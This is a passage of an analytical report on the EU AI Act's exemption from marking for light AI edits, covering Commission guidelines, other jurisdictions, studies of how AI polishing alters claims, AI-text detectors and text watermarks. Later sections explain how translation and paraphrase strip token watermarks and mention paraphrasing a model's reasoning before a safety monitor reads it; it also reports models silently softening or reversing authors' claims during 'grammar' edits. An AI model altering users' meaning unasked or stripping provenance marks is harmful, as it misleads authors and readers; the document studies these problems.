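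National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for a narrower group of systems, including those whose provider also supplies the underlying model. Different authorities could judge the same kind of edit differently until the Court of Justice of the European Union settles the matter.

Marking has been compulsory since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, gave older systems until 2 December. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes the amendment as formally adopted.

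The Commission published the guidelines and approved their content on 20 July, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready and stated that the guidelines would apply only from then. The duty to mark therefore began before the guidance on its exceptions formally applied. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted but gives no separate date for the formal adoption. It offers them in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages, all except Romanian. Even after adoption, the guidelines aren't binding. They tell companies how the Commission interprets the law, and the Court may interpret it differently.

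### What the guidelines count as a light edit

Points 89 to 92 of the guidelines, in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), deal with the exceptions. Point 89 introduces them, and the next three explain those that concern editing:

- **Point 90** defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating new content. The purpose may be to remove obvious errors, or to meet requirements on layout, accessibility or the customs of a profession. Editing goes further than this if it changes the content materially in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent".
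- **Point 91** says when an alteration of the input is substantial. The assessment has to consider the format, the type of media, the style, and any changes that affect meaning, style or intent. It depends on the specific case.
- **Point 92** covers systems that can both write and edit. Their minor edits remain exempt even though their other output needs a mark.

The Commission relies on words of degree and provides no similarity score, threshold or weighting of the factors. It considers an alteration "substantial" if the system manipulated the content "significantly", but it does not define "significantly".

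Because the test includes style and intent, rewrite E, the sceptical version of the loan sentence, would probably need a mark although it kept the facts. The Commission also gives examples, and those for text and speech include:

| Exempt | Needs a mark |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling | Summarising a text |
| Minor polishing of language and style | Paraphrasing or rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
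| Translating a text | Imitating a specific person's voice realistically |
| Transcribing a conversation | |
| Formatting and converting files | |
| Turning a disabled person's own input into speech or text with assistive technology | |

The examples don't all apply the same test. Stylistic polishing, for instance, is exempt only if it does not change the style. The Commission presumably means that small changes of style are harmless, so whether polishing is exempt depends on what counts as small.

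The entry on paraphrase creates a more serious problem. Under points 90 and 91, a material change to meaning, style *or* intent is enough to require a mark, but the example describes rewriting that changes style, structure *and* meaning. Suppose a system turns a formal report into a chatty blog post and keeps every fact. The post needs a mark under the general points because its style changed, but it may not need one under the example because the meaning stayed the same. The general points probably prevail, since the examples are meant to illustrate them, but a company could reasonably cite either.

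The Commission applies a separate test to assistive technology, exempting it because it does not alter the meaning, without mentioning style. A communication aid that expands "coffee no sugar" into "Could I have a coffee without sugar, please?" changes the style considerably. Exempting it is surely right, since a mark would suggest that a person who speaks through a machine isn't the author of her own words. But that justification depends on who is speaking and why, which "meaning, style or intent" doesn't fully capture.

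### The same test with different answers

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, which it published for comment on 8 May 2026, used almost the same definitions. They already referred to meaning, style and intent, and to a case-specific assessment. The examples, however, changed a great deal in the ten weeks before the final text:

| Edit | Draft, May 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
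|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling | Exempt | Exempt |
| Minor stylistic polishing | Not mentioned | Exempt |
| Transcribing a conversation | Not mentioned | Exempt |
| Translating a text | Mark | Exempt |
| Summarising a text | Mark | Mark |
| Paraphrasing a text | Not mentioned | Mark if it changes style, structure and meaning |
| Colourising a black-and-white image | Mark | Exempt |
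| Deleting or obscuring a background | Mark | Exempt |
| Blurring a face | Mark | Exempt |
| Altering a person's body shape | Mark | Mark |

Four kinds of edit that required marking under the draft became exempt in July, although the definition stayed the same. A company that had followed the draft would have built marking into its translation service unnecessarily.

The argument that the draft simply misapplied a sound test is a fairly good defence of the Commission on translation, which aims to preserve meaning. It is weaker on colourising, because the system has to invent the colour of a uniform or a flag, and a wrong guess could change which army a viewer thinks is in the photograph. The draft treated adding information absent from the original as a semantic change. The final text still requires a mark for inserted objects that change the meaning, but lists colourising among standard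 adjustments.

The final text also treats missing information unevenly. It requires a mark on a faithful summary, which adds no claims to its source but leaves some out, yet it exempts deleting the background of a photograph, which also leaves information out. The exemption makes sense when the background is an empty wall. But if the background shows that a politician was speaking to an almost empty square, deleting it could mislead more people than most summaries do. The Commission also requires a mark when removing objects or persons changes the meaning, so a provider has to decide whether the square counts as background or as an object.

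These examples settle the common cases, giving a company that offers a spelling checker or a translation service a much clearer answer than the statute alone would. But the reversals suggest that people can't reliably derive the list of examples from the definition.

### Reasons given in the consultation

The Commission expected difficult cases. In an earlier consultation questionnaire, which the human-rights organisation WITNESS (2025) reproduces, it asked for examples of systems whose status was unclear and of systems that might fall under the editing exceptions.

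In its *Consultation Response* (2026), AFME, an association of banks and other firms in Europe's financial markets, objected to the draft's example of translation, arguing that it seemed to contradict the draft's own definitions. AFME also pointed to the consequences for banks that work across borders. It asked whether the mark would apply to the translation or to the final document, and how the mark would fit documents with a legally prescribed format, such as the information sheet that retail investors receive.

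AFME also argued more broadly that changes to style or structure should not generally count as substantial, for instance when a summary draws only on the text it summarises. The Commission exempted translation but kept style in the test and left summaries on the list of edits that need a mark. AFME also proposed exempting text that a person had reviewed from machine-readable marking, but the final guidelines contain no such exception.

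Locize attributes the reversal on translation to objections in the consultation. This is plausible, since AFME had pointed out the contradiction and the Commission removed it. But the Commission gives no reason for the change in its points on the exceptions, so the objections may be only part of the reason.

As Locize sets out the arguments about translation, the case for an exemption is that a person wrote the source and a faithful translation preserves its meaning. The case against is that the model generates every sentence of the translation and can get the words, register or structure wrong. Both sides describe the process accurately, but they disagree about whether a mark should show readers where the ideas came from, which would justify the exemption, or where the sentences came from, which would justify the draft.

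The guidelines give some support to the second purpose, since they say that marking concerns how content came about and its artificial origin, not who created it. By that standard, even a perfect machine translation has an artificial origin. The exemption therefore seems to rest on the judgment that readers lose little by not being told of that origin, which may be true of a hotel's website and less true of a witness statement.

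In its *Stakeholder consultation on the draft Guidelines on the transparency requirements* (2026), ACT, an association of small technology companies, asked authorities to judge compliance when a system goes on sale or changes substantially, rather than for each output. A provider could then test its grammar tool on a sample, show that it rarely changed the meaning, and sell it as exempt. The Commission kept the case-specific assessment for alterations of the input, but didn't say how a provider with millions of daily users should carry one out.

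### Hard cases

An edit can change a message's tone while keeping every fact. Suppose a customer writes, "You lost my parcel, and I want a refund by Friday," and an AI system rewrites this more politely as "Unfortunately, you lost my parcel, and I would appreciate a refund by Friday." The company still learns what happened, what the customer wants and when, but the demand has become closer to a request.

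The wording favours requiring a mark if the change is substantial, because there would be no reason to list style separately if a change of style counted only when it also changed the meaning. But "intent" could support leaving the letter unmarked, since the guidelines don't specify whose intent matters. If the customer asked for a politer letter, the system carried out her intent, even though it changed the intent a reader would infer from the first version.

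The company that receives the letter also has little use for a mark, because it would handle either version the same way. But a teacher who had set letter-writing as homework would want to know that a machine wrote the polite phrasing. A provider usually can't tell which of them will read the letter.

A grammar fix can reverse a claim. A researcher writes, "The drug didn't have no effect on blood pressure," meaning that it had some. A grammar checker treats the double negative as a mistake and changes the sentence to "The drug didn't have any effect on blood pressure."

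The better reading is that this sentence needs a mark, although the system did not detect that it had made more than a routine fix. Under point 90, editing that materially affects the meaning is no longer standard editing, which suggests that the exemption does not apply. A company could argue that a failed correction is still a correction, because grammar correction is the first item on the exempt list and the statute exempts a system to the extent that it performs such a function, as this one did.

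A provider that used word overlap to decide which edits to mark would leave this reversal of meaning unmarked, because it keeps nearly all the words. The provider would also mark a French translation, which is exempt, because it keeps hardly any of them.

Some corrections should change what the text says. Suppose the researcher typed "now" for "not", and wrote that the drug "is now safe for children". A checker that restores "not" reverses the literal meaning but recovers the intended one. This correction could require a mark, because changing any one of "meaning, style or intent" is enough. That would be a strange result for fixing a typo. Point 90 counts removing obvious errors as standard editing, but this error is obvious only to someone who already knows that the drug is unsafe.

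The example exempts AI translations of text without clearly requiring them to be accurate. The condition about not changing the meaning appears earlier in the same entry, attached to polishing. If a translation of the loan sentence turned annual expenses into monthly ones, it would need a mark under the general test but not under the example. Locize takes the general test to control, so a translation that condenses the source or gives it a new angle may need a mark. This reading is sensible, but it means that translation is not exempt as a category, and the provider has to know whether each translation kept the meaning.

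If a user asks a system to polish a paragraph ten times in a row, each edit may be minor, but together they may change the meaning as well as the style. The guidelines refer to the input that the user provides, which at each step is the previous version. Comparing with the user's first draft would be safer, but a provider may not have it if the user has started a new conversation or switched to another company's tool.

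The clause refers only to input data, so an edit can be exempt even if another AI system wrote the draft, although the usual argument for the exemption assumes a human author. A translation provider would then not have to mark its translation of a machine-written article, and a watermark based on the original's choice of words would not normally survive the change of language. Readers could end up with an unmarked article that no person wrote, even though both providers had followed the rules. The Commission encourages platforms and others who distribute content to preserve existing marks, but they can't preserve a watermark that the translation has already destroyed.

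All of these cases are harder because a text watermark is added while the model is choosing tokens, before there is a finished edit to compare with the draft. A provider could decide from the user's request, so that "fix my grammar" produces unmarked text and "make this more persuasive" produces marked text. This would take little computation and get most cases right, but it ignores the result, so the researcher's reversed claim would go unmarked. The provider could instead generate the edit, compare it with the draft, and generate it again with a watermark if the meaning had changed. That takes more computation, and the second version may contain a different error. A provider can avoid the decision by marking everything, as Anthropic does with Claude, because the law exempts light edits from marking but doesn't forbid marking them.

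### Disclosure to readers follows another test

Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to tell readers when AI has generated or manipulated a text that they publish to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as health or politics. The main exemption depends on human review and editorial responsibility, not on how much the meaning changed.

The review must examine the substance of the text. The Commission excludes purely formal checks, such as correcting spelling. Locize quotes one qualifying example from the guidelines, an AI-supported translation of a human-written article that a person then reviewed. This implies that the translation would need a disclosure without the review.

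If a health authority publishes an unreviewed AI translation of a vaccination notice, the translation system's provider doesn't have to mark it, because translation counts as a light edit. The authority still has to disclose the use of AI, because the translation counts as AI-generated or manipulated text. The two rules are compatible because the exceptions in one paragraph don't apply to the other, but they differ on whether AI changed the text in a way that matters.

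A rule based on review is practical because an authority can ask who checked the text, when, and what they had the power to change, and an editor can keep a record of the answers. Review doesn't establish that the meaning survived, since a reviewer may miss an error, but the rule makes a named person responsible for finding it. According to Locize, the exemption lapses if AI reformulates the text after the editor has approved it, so no one has to decide whether the late change was small.

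### Other rules on light editing

Governments and publishers elsewhere have drawn the line differently, starting with whether they regulate text at all.

India's amended information technology rules, which took effect in February 2026, apply to synthetic audio and visual material. They exempt routine or good-faith editing, including colour adjustment, noise reduction and transcription, if it doesn't materially alter the substance, context or meaning of the original. The test includes context instead of style, which suits pictures and recordings because an accurate clip can mislead when someone has cut what came before it. Good faith also depends on the editor's motive, which can't be measured by comparing two files.

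California's AI Transparency Act, signed in 2024, covers images, video and audio but not text, so it needs no exemption for proofreading.

China's 2025 labelling measures cover text. They build on earlier rules for "deep synthesis", the term Chinese regulators use for AI-generated media. Those rules name services that generate or edit text as a person would, and end with a general category for services that generate or significantly change information. They have no separate exemption for proofreading. The word "significantly" raises the same question of degree as "substantially" in the EU's exemption for edits, but in the Chinese rules it helps define which services need a label.

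Publishers have tried to describe acceptable editing more directly. The academic publisher Springer Nature does not require authors to declare AI-assisted copy-editing, which its policy defines as improving the readability and style of human-written text and correcting errors in grammar, spelling, punctuation and tone. The definition excludes generative editorial work and autonomous content creation. A scientist could therefore have AI make a whole paper more formal without declaring it, while the AI system's provider might have to mark the result under EU law. This difference is reasonable because a journal's readers mostly care who is responsible for the findings, but an author who follows the journal's policy could still submit a paper that a detector flags.

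English-language Wikipedia adopted a stricter rule in March 2026. Editors may not use language models to generate or rewrite articles. They may accept a model's basic copy-edits to their own writing if they review the edits and the model adds no content of its own.

| Rule | Covers text | Treatment of light edits | What must not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | Yes | Exempt from marking | Meaning, style or intent |
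| India | No | Exempt, if routine or in good faith | Substance, context or meaning |
| California | No | Not relevant to text | Not applicable |
| China | Yes | No separate exemption for proofreading | Information, if the change is significant |
| Springer Nature | Yes | No declaration needed | Human authorship of the content |
| Wikipedia | Yes | Allowed after human review | Content, and its support in the sources |

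Wikipedia's guideline warns that a model may change a sentence so that the cited sources no longer support it. An editor can check for this by opening the source, without deciding whether the two versions are alike in every respect. The researcher's reversed claim about blood pressure would fail this check if the cited trial had found an effect. Most of the writing that the EU exemption covers, such as private letters, has no cited sources, so the check can't be applied to it. For a report, a news article or a medical leaflet, the check would often be easier to apply than "meaning, style or intent".

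## Measuring how far AI editing changes a text

An exemption for light edits conflates the size of an edit with its effect on meaning. For example, an AI system might rewrite "The board rejected the plan after the engineers reported their results" as "The engineers reported their results, and the board then turned the plan down", which rearranges the whole sentence but reports the same events. It might instead replace "rejected" with "approved", a one-word edit that reverses the decision.

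Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measure the size of an edit with an edit ratio. This is the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. The ratio is 11/13 (0.85) for the faithful rewrite and 1/11 (0.09) for the false one.

Measuring how an edit affects meaning requires some knowledge of the document. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, wrote a separate comparison for each of 52 kinds of professional document. For a recipe, the software extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while changing it to 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredient list has no effect. General-purpose measures,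 including an LLM judge, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in these scores. The method suits documents whose important facts have known places, unlike a letter of complaint.

### Grading the amount of AI editing

Most attempts to grade AI editing measure the amount of editing. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, asked five language models to polish 300 human-written texts to four degrees, from "extremely minor" to "major", and separately to change between 1% and 75% of the words. They then ran twelve AI-text detectors on the results.

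The detectors, which were built to separate human from machine writing, mostly failed to measure how much a text had been edited. One flagged 48% of texts with minor polish and 52% of those with major polish. Another flagged about 10% of texts whether the model had been told to change 1% of the words or 75%. Three commercial detectors flagged 32%, 43% and 65% of texts that had received extremely minor edits from Llama 2, an older model.

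Saha and Feizi discarded every polished text whose embedding had a cosine similarity below 0.85 with the original's. Their design should have produced 16,500 polished texts and they kept about 14,400, so the filter apparently removed one in eight, including 39% of those polished by Llama 2. These were the texts that polishing had changed most, so the remaining data can't show how often polishing changes a text that much.

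Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, trained a detector for the grading task itself. They collected reviews, stories, news and educational articles from before 2022, and had three language models edit them using prompts from a list of 303. For each pair they calculated how far the edit had moved the text, and trained a model to predict that number from the edited version alone. They tried two measures of distance:

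- **Cosine distance** between the embeddings of the two texts.
- **Soft n-grams**, the share of phrases in the edited text that closely resemble some phrase in the original.

To check the measures, three annotators compared two edited versions of each of 100 texts and chose the one with more AI edits. When the researchers treated each measure as a fourth annotator, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.67 for cosine distance and 0.66 for soft n-grams. The annotators judged the amount of editing, so this is evidence that the measures track that amount, but little evidence of whether they track changes in meaning.

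EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for the best earlier system tested. On Saha and Feizi's texts, its scores correlated at 0.80 with edit distance and at 0.61 with loss of embedding similarity. In a test of nine Grammarly commands, EditLens gave the lowest scores to the output of "Fix any mistakes" and the highest to the output of "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed".

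Thai and colleagues treat very small edits as human writing. *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of detectors for scientific text, reuses their scale, on which a cosine distance d gives an editing degree of

(d − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03),

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The change from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" had a similarity of 0.96 in Frias's audit. That is a distance of 0.04 and an editing degree of 0.08. The negated sentence about research grants, at 0.98, would get 0 and count as untouched. Other embedding models produced those two similarities, so the exact degrees might differ, but the scale clearly has no special place for reversals.

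*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines the total amount of editing, S, as the product of scope and intensity. Scope, Q, is the share of words that the AI affected, and intensity, M, is the average size of the change to those words. A text with half its words lightly changed (Q = 0.5, M = 0.2) and one with a tenth of its words newly inserted (Q = 0.1, M = 1) both have S = 0.1, although an editor would regard them very differently.

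MixDetect located edited words fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.885. It was much worse at estimating how much a single substituted word differed from the original, with a correlation of 0.38. The reference values for that difference also come from embeddings, so replacing "rejected" with "approved" would probably count as a mild change.

Neither method registers deletions. Bao and colleagues label words in the edited text, so a deleted "not" has no label. Thai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the soft n-gram measure. A leaflet whose only warning was deleted would count as unedited, and so would a summary made by deleting sentences, although the European Commission's guidelines require a mark on summaries.

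Shan and colleagues ran EditLens on a much larger collection, 273,420 versions of human texts edited by three open-weight models. The larger version of EditLens caught 91% of edited texts while flagging 5% of unedited ones. This is strong evidence that AI editing leaves detectable traces, though the editing prompts came from Thai and colleagues' own list. A simpler classifier used 14 features of style, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. It separated edited from fully generated text almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.98) but was weaker at separating edited from human text (0.80), because edited texts stay close to the originals on those features.

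### What models change when asked only to correct or polish

The size of an edit matters much more if polishing can alter a claim. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. They had three small commercial models revise the essays under several instructions, including one to fix only grammar and one to make minimal edits, and compared the results with the students' own revisions.

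The models moved the essays mostly in the same direction in embedding space, and much further than the students did. Even under the minimal instruction, they used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for the cars. Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, dropped "perhaps" and changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which contradicted the essay's conclusion.

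These results probably overstate how much a plain grammar check changes a text. In the main comparison, the models also received an expert's feedback on the essay, which often concerned its content, so their instructions conflicted. Embedding distance also mixes changes in wording with changes in meaning, and the study doesn't report how often claims were altered.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) report such rates for newer models in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and had a language model list the 482 claims in them. The same model then recorded whether each rewrite kept, strengthened, weakened, narrowed, retracted or dropped each claim.

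When asked only to polish a text, six models weakened or narrowed 3–11% of the claims and retracted almost none. In a separate test, three models polished the same paragraphs three times in a row, and none retracted more than 0.6% of the claims in any round. Other requests had much larger effects. When asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted 8%, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%. GPT-6 Astra retracted claims about as often when asked for scientific accuracy as when the request mentioned review.

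This is fairly good news for a provider that decides from the user's request which edits to mark, because the request predicts much of the change. But polishing softened 3–11% of claims, and the paragraphs had about six claims each. If the changes were independent, polishing would soften at least one claim in 17–50% of paragraphs. The true share is probably lower, since changes tend to cluster in the same paragraphs. However, the 3–11% excludes claims that the model dropped or strengthened, for example by deleting a "perhaps".

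Some changes improve a text. Two doctoral students checked how GPT-6 Astra had changed 58 claims, most of which it had apparently retracted when asked to address reviewers' concerns. Both students agreed that the full paper justified 28 of the changes and that 10 were unnecessary. Even a justified change could require a mark, as with the researcher's corrected typo.

Models also edit text that needs no correction. *CLFEC* (2026), a benchmark for correcting professional writing in Chinese, includes passages without errors. On these passages, one correction method using the model DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.15 edits per 100 characters. A more elaborate method, in which the model worked as an agent, reduced the rate to 0.39. Many of these edits may be harmless, but a user who asks for corrections has no reason to expect them.

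AI editing can change a text's tone and apparent stance even when it keeps every claim. In the main study in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions, and one of three language models produced another version. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. Ratings moved by an average of 6.0 points on 100-point scales when the model was given the writer's full paragraph and told to "improve" it, and by 4.8 points when it was told to "rewrite" it.

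Across all conditions, including those where the model worked only from notes or a numerical rating, AI made writers seem more confident (by 7.8 points), more extreme in their opinions (4.5) and less angry (3.7). Part of the average shift was a gain in clarity, which most writers would welcome. But an instruction to "improve" a paragraph, which is close to what many people mean by polishing, changed what readers believed about the author.

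AI editing can make a text sound more certain or less certain, so a regulator can't assume a bias in one direction and correct for it. Röttger and colleagues found that AI made political writers sound more certain, while Liao and colleagues found that recent GPT models, when asked to prepare a paper for review, made scientists sound less certain. *SciZoom* (2026) found 22.8% fewer hedging words, such as "may" and "suggest", in machine-learning abstracts from the period after language models became common, though other changes in the field could have contributed.

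Repeated edits can do more damage. Laban and colleagues had 19 models make and then undo long series of edits, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and merging it again. The best model had lost only 3% of the content after two steps, but after 20 steps the three best models had corrupted about 25% on average. These tasks are far heavier than polishing, and Liao and colleagues saw no such build-up over three rounds of polishing.

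### Whether authors notice

An author who reads the AI version could in principle catch a change in meaning. When Röttger and colleagues asked writers to edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, the writers changed it in only 23% of cases, usually very slightly. They preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

But most of the writers said they would not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 writers, warnings that AI tends to do this had no reliable effect on how often they edited or preferred the AI version. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration. Using a model trained on readers' ratings to select among several candidate paragraphs cut the exaggeration by 55%, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%.

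Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, some with access to a language model. Those who relied on it heavily said their essays were less in their own voice, yet they were as satisfied as people who had worked alone. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that researchers made fewer changes to AI-written abstracts than to human-written ones, and were more confident in their edits when they didn't know the source.

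A writer's approval is therefore weak evidence that the meaning stayed the same, though it may be better evidence that the text says what the writer intended. In the main study, 52% of the writers who preferred the AI paragraph said one reason was that it reflected their opinion better than their own words had. Some of them were probably right, since people often write less clearly than they think. The participants were paid and wrote about assigned topics, and someone signing a contract or a witness statement might read more carefully.

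### The missing original

Anyone who finds a text online usually lacks the input that the exemption depends on. Let Δ(x, y) be the change from original x to edited text y. A detector has to estimate it from y alone, and Thai and colleagues show that the best possible estimate, if large errors count heavily, is the average

E[Δ(X, y) | Y = y],

taken over all the originals X that could have led to that text.

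Suppose a regulator finds the sentence "The board approved the plan after the engineers reported their results." The author may have written exactly that, or she may have written "aproved" and an AI editor fixed the spelling, or she may have written "rejected" and the editor changed the word. A detector must give the same score in all three cases because the final text is the same. More training data won't help, since the cases differ only in the author's draft, which the detector never receives.

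Detectors can estimate the size of an edit because heavier editing tends to leave more of the wording that language models favour. But an edit can change the meaning without adding any such wording. For example, replacing "rejected" with "approved" reverses a decision but makes the text no more typical of AI.

In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues address a related difficulty by classifying texts by both creator and editor, because human text polished by AI and AI text disguised as human writing often have different policy consequences. It would help a regulator to know that a person wrote the first draft, but the regulator still wouldn't know what the draft said.

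Errors also matter more for single texts than for large collections. Suppose one text in ten has been edited by AI, and a detector performs as EditLens did for Shan and colleagues. Among 1,000 texts, it would flag 91 of the 100 edited ones and 45 of the 900 unedited ones. About a third of the flagged texts would therefore be unedited, and accusing a particular author on this basis would be reckless. A regulator who knows the error rates can still correct for them when estimating how common AI editing is on a news site or in school essays.

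Tests with known originals can estimate how often a tool changes a text's meaning. A regulator could submit a set of drafts to a company's grammar tool and count the altered claims, as Liao and colleagues did. If none of n randomly chosen drafts comes back with a changed meaning, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 clean results would put it below about 1%. This fits the trade association ACT's proposal to judge a system when it goes on sale. But at a rate of 1%, a tool that edits a million texts a day would change the meaning of 10,000 of them, and the test wouldn't identify which ones.

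Measuring how far an AI edit changed a text requires comparing the result with the original. The provider could do this during the edit and keep only the score, which would avoid storing the text. A regulator would then have to trust the provider's measure and couldn't repeat the comparison later. The user may still have the draft, but a draft submitted after a dispute has begun doesn't prove what the system received.

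## Whether one standard could serve all three uses

A regulator could trust a provider's score more easily if everyone measured changes in meaning the same way. Watermark researchers and safety teams could use the same standard, provided that they and the regulator want the same verdict on any given rewrite.

### Five rewrites under three tests

Suppose the loan sentence appears in three cases. In the first, it is part of a long report by a watermarked model, and an attacker rewrites the report to remove the watermark. In the second, it is part of another model's reasoning, which a safety team paraphrases before a monitor reads it. In the third, a bank clerk wrote it herself and asked an AI editor to improve it. The table below applies approximate paraphrase to the attack, sameness of use to the reasoning, and the European Commission's guidelines to the clerk's draft.

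| Rewrite | Does the attack keep the meaning? | Can it replace the reasoning? | Is the edit exempt from marking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, "reported" | Yes | Yes for the loan decision, no if the monitor checks whether anyone verified the figure | Doubtful, because it restructures the sentence and adds "reported" |
| B, "monthly" | No | No | No |
| C, "considerable" | Borderline | No, because the amount is missing | No |
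| D, French | Yes, for someone who reads French | Yes, if the monitor reads French | Yes |
| E, sceptical | Yes | No, because it adds a doubt that the model did not express | Probably not, because it changes the style |

B fails for every use, and D passes for every use if the reader knows French. Whether the other three pass depends on the use. An attacker can add a sceptical tone and still have a usable report, but a monitor who read E would think the model distrusted the applicant.

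These cases are deliberately awkward, so they don't show how often the tests for the three uses would give different results in practice. Most AI edits to a clerk's letter probably fix commas and spelling, and those edits would pass any of the tests.

### What happens to a watermarked text in translation

EU rules already depend in two places on whether meaning stays the same, and the results are not very consistent. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, sets out how providers can comply with the marking duty. According to the law firm MLGTS, the Commission gave its opinion on the Code on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate the next day.

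Under Measure 3.3 of the Code, a provider's marks should withstand typical processing as far as technically feasible. The examples for text include replacing words, paraphrasing and "translation cycles", in which a text is translated into another language and back. The Commission's guidelines, by contrast, require a new mark for some paraphrasing but exempt translation.

These rules don't contradict each other, because Measure 3.3 concerns the mark that a text already has and the guidelines concern the mark that an editing system must add. But a text can fall between them. Suppose a user asks provider P's chatbot for a 400-word article in English, copies it, and pastes it into provider Q's translation service:

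1. P watermarks the article. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the watermark is its only mark.
2. Q receives the text without any label. Measure 1.2 asks signatories to preserve existing metadata when their systems transform a text, but it doesn't cover watermarks.
3. Q's system writes a French version with new tokens. If the watermark was in the choice of words, P's detector now finds green tokens about as often as chance would produce them.
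4. Q adds no mark of its own, because translation is exempt.
5. A French reader tries both companies' detectors, and neither finds anything.

If the user had uploaded a Word file instead, Q should have kept the metadata that identified the article as AI-generated. Whether the translation carries a mark can therefore depend on whether the user uploaded a file or pasted the text. Measure 1.2 also prohibits signatories from offering tools whose purpose is to circumvent marks, but that is not the purpose of an ordinary translation service.

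Measure 3.3 does not list one-way translation, but its list ends with "etc.", so a regulator could still interpret it as including one-way translation. A watermark in the choice of words survives one-way translation less easily than a translation cycle. A French translation shares almost no tokens with the English original, but translating it back into English restores many of the original words and some of the watermark with them.

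Some watermarks are meant to survive translation, but this may make them weaker in other ways. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, tested six watermarks on 200-token texts from two language models, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector for XSIR, a watermark designed for use across languages, caught 96% of unedited texts. After synonyms replaced half the words, it caught only 48% for one model and 56% for the other, the lowest rates of the six. Unigram, which uses the same green list at every position, was still detected in 90% and 99.5% of texts. The published results don't show whether the texts kept their meaning after the replacements.

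The gap between the two rules can be stated precisely. Let X be the set of edits that are exempt from marking, and R the set of edits that a watermark survives. AI-written text stays marked after a single edit by a law-abiding provider if

X ⊆ R,

because every edit then either leaves the old mark in place or requires a new one. Translation into French is in X but usually not in R. If Q had rewritten the article so freely that its meaning changed, Q would have had to add its own watermark, and the reader would still have learned that the text came from AI. The text lost its mark because Q's rewrite was faithful.

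This condition requires only that the exemption cover no edit that destroys existing watermarks, so the two rules could still define meaning differently. The EU could limit the exemption to human-written input, but Q would then have to recognise P's watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues want signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, which might help. But they also allow providers to restrict plain-text detectors to verified experts, because the results can mislead.

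A watermark that survived every edit would make it easier to commit the false attribution that Le and colleagues warn about. Puccetti describes a general trade-off between making marks hard to remove and making them hard to forge. Under Measure 3.3, signatories should test for both removal and misleading modification. To do well on both tests, a detector would have to distinguish edits that keep the meaning from edits that change it, which it can't do by counting green tokens.

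### The case for a shared standard

A shared standard would make results comparable. The removal studies that checked the attacked text at all used either a rescaled BERTScore or a measure of translation quality, so readers can't tell which attack kept more of the meaning. Shared terms would also prevent misunderstandings. The proof by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues concerns the quality of a response, which may mean something quite different after the attack, but Puccetti describes it as proving that any watermark can be removed while the text keeps its meaning. He adds that Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) found that watermarks can resist the attack in practice. To compare these results, readers would need to know whether both teams required the attacked text to keep its meaning or only to be a good answer.

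The Code also allows for a common benchmark. Measure 4.2 lets signatories test their marks against internal benchmarks until recognised ones emerge, particularly any that the Commission's AI Office endorses. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*, though some only publish AI content and don't need to test marks.

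Internal benchmarks give providers a lot of freedom. Gumma and colleagues' tests show that detection of the same watermark can depend heavily on the paraphraser. Two providers with that watermark could each truthfully report testing it against paraphrasing, yet publish very different figures. Requiring everyone to use the same paraphraser would remove most of the difference, but a provider could still discard rewrites that evaded detection as unfaithful, so a benchmark would also need a common test of meaning. This argument applies only to watermark tests, since Measure 4.2 doesn't deal with reasoning or the editing exemption.

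The best argument for a shared standard is that the same errors occur in all three uses. A safety team's paraphraser turned annual expenses into monthly ones, an AI grammar edit contradicted a student's conclusion, and replacing words at random can cause either kind of error in a watermark removal test. A measure that misses a changed number or a lost "not" in one use will miss it in the others. All three uses need tests for these errors, and there is little reason to develop them separately.

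### The case against

The uses differ in which errors do more harm, so they often need conflicting similarity thresholds. Puccetti considers it worse to attribute human writing to AI than to miss AI writing. For the editing exemption, that favours a low threshold, so that few lightly edited human texts get a mark. A safety team that paraphrases reasoning about medical treatment would want a high threshold, because a changed dose is worse than a discarded paraphrase.

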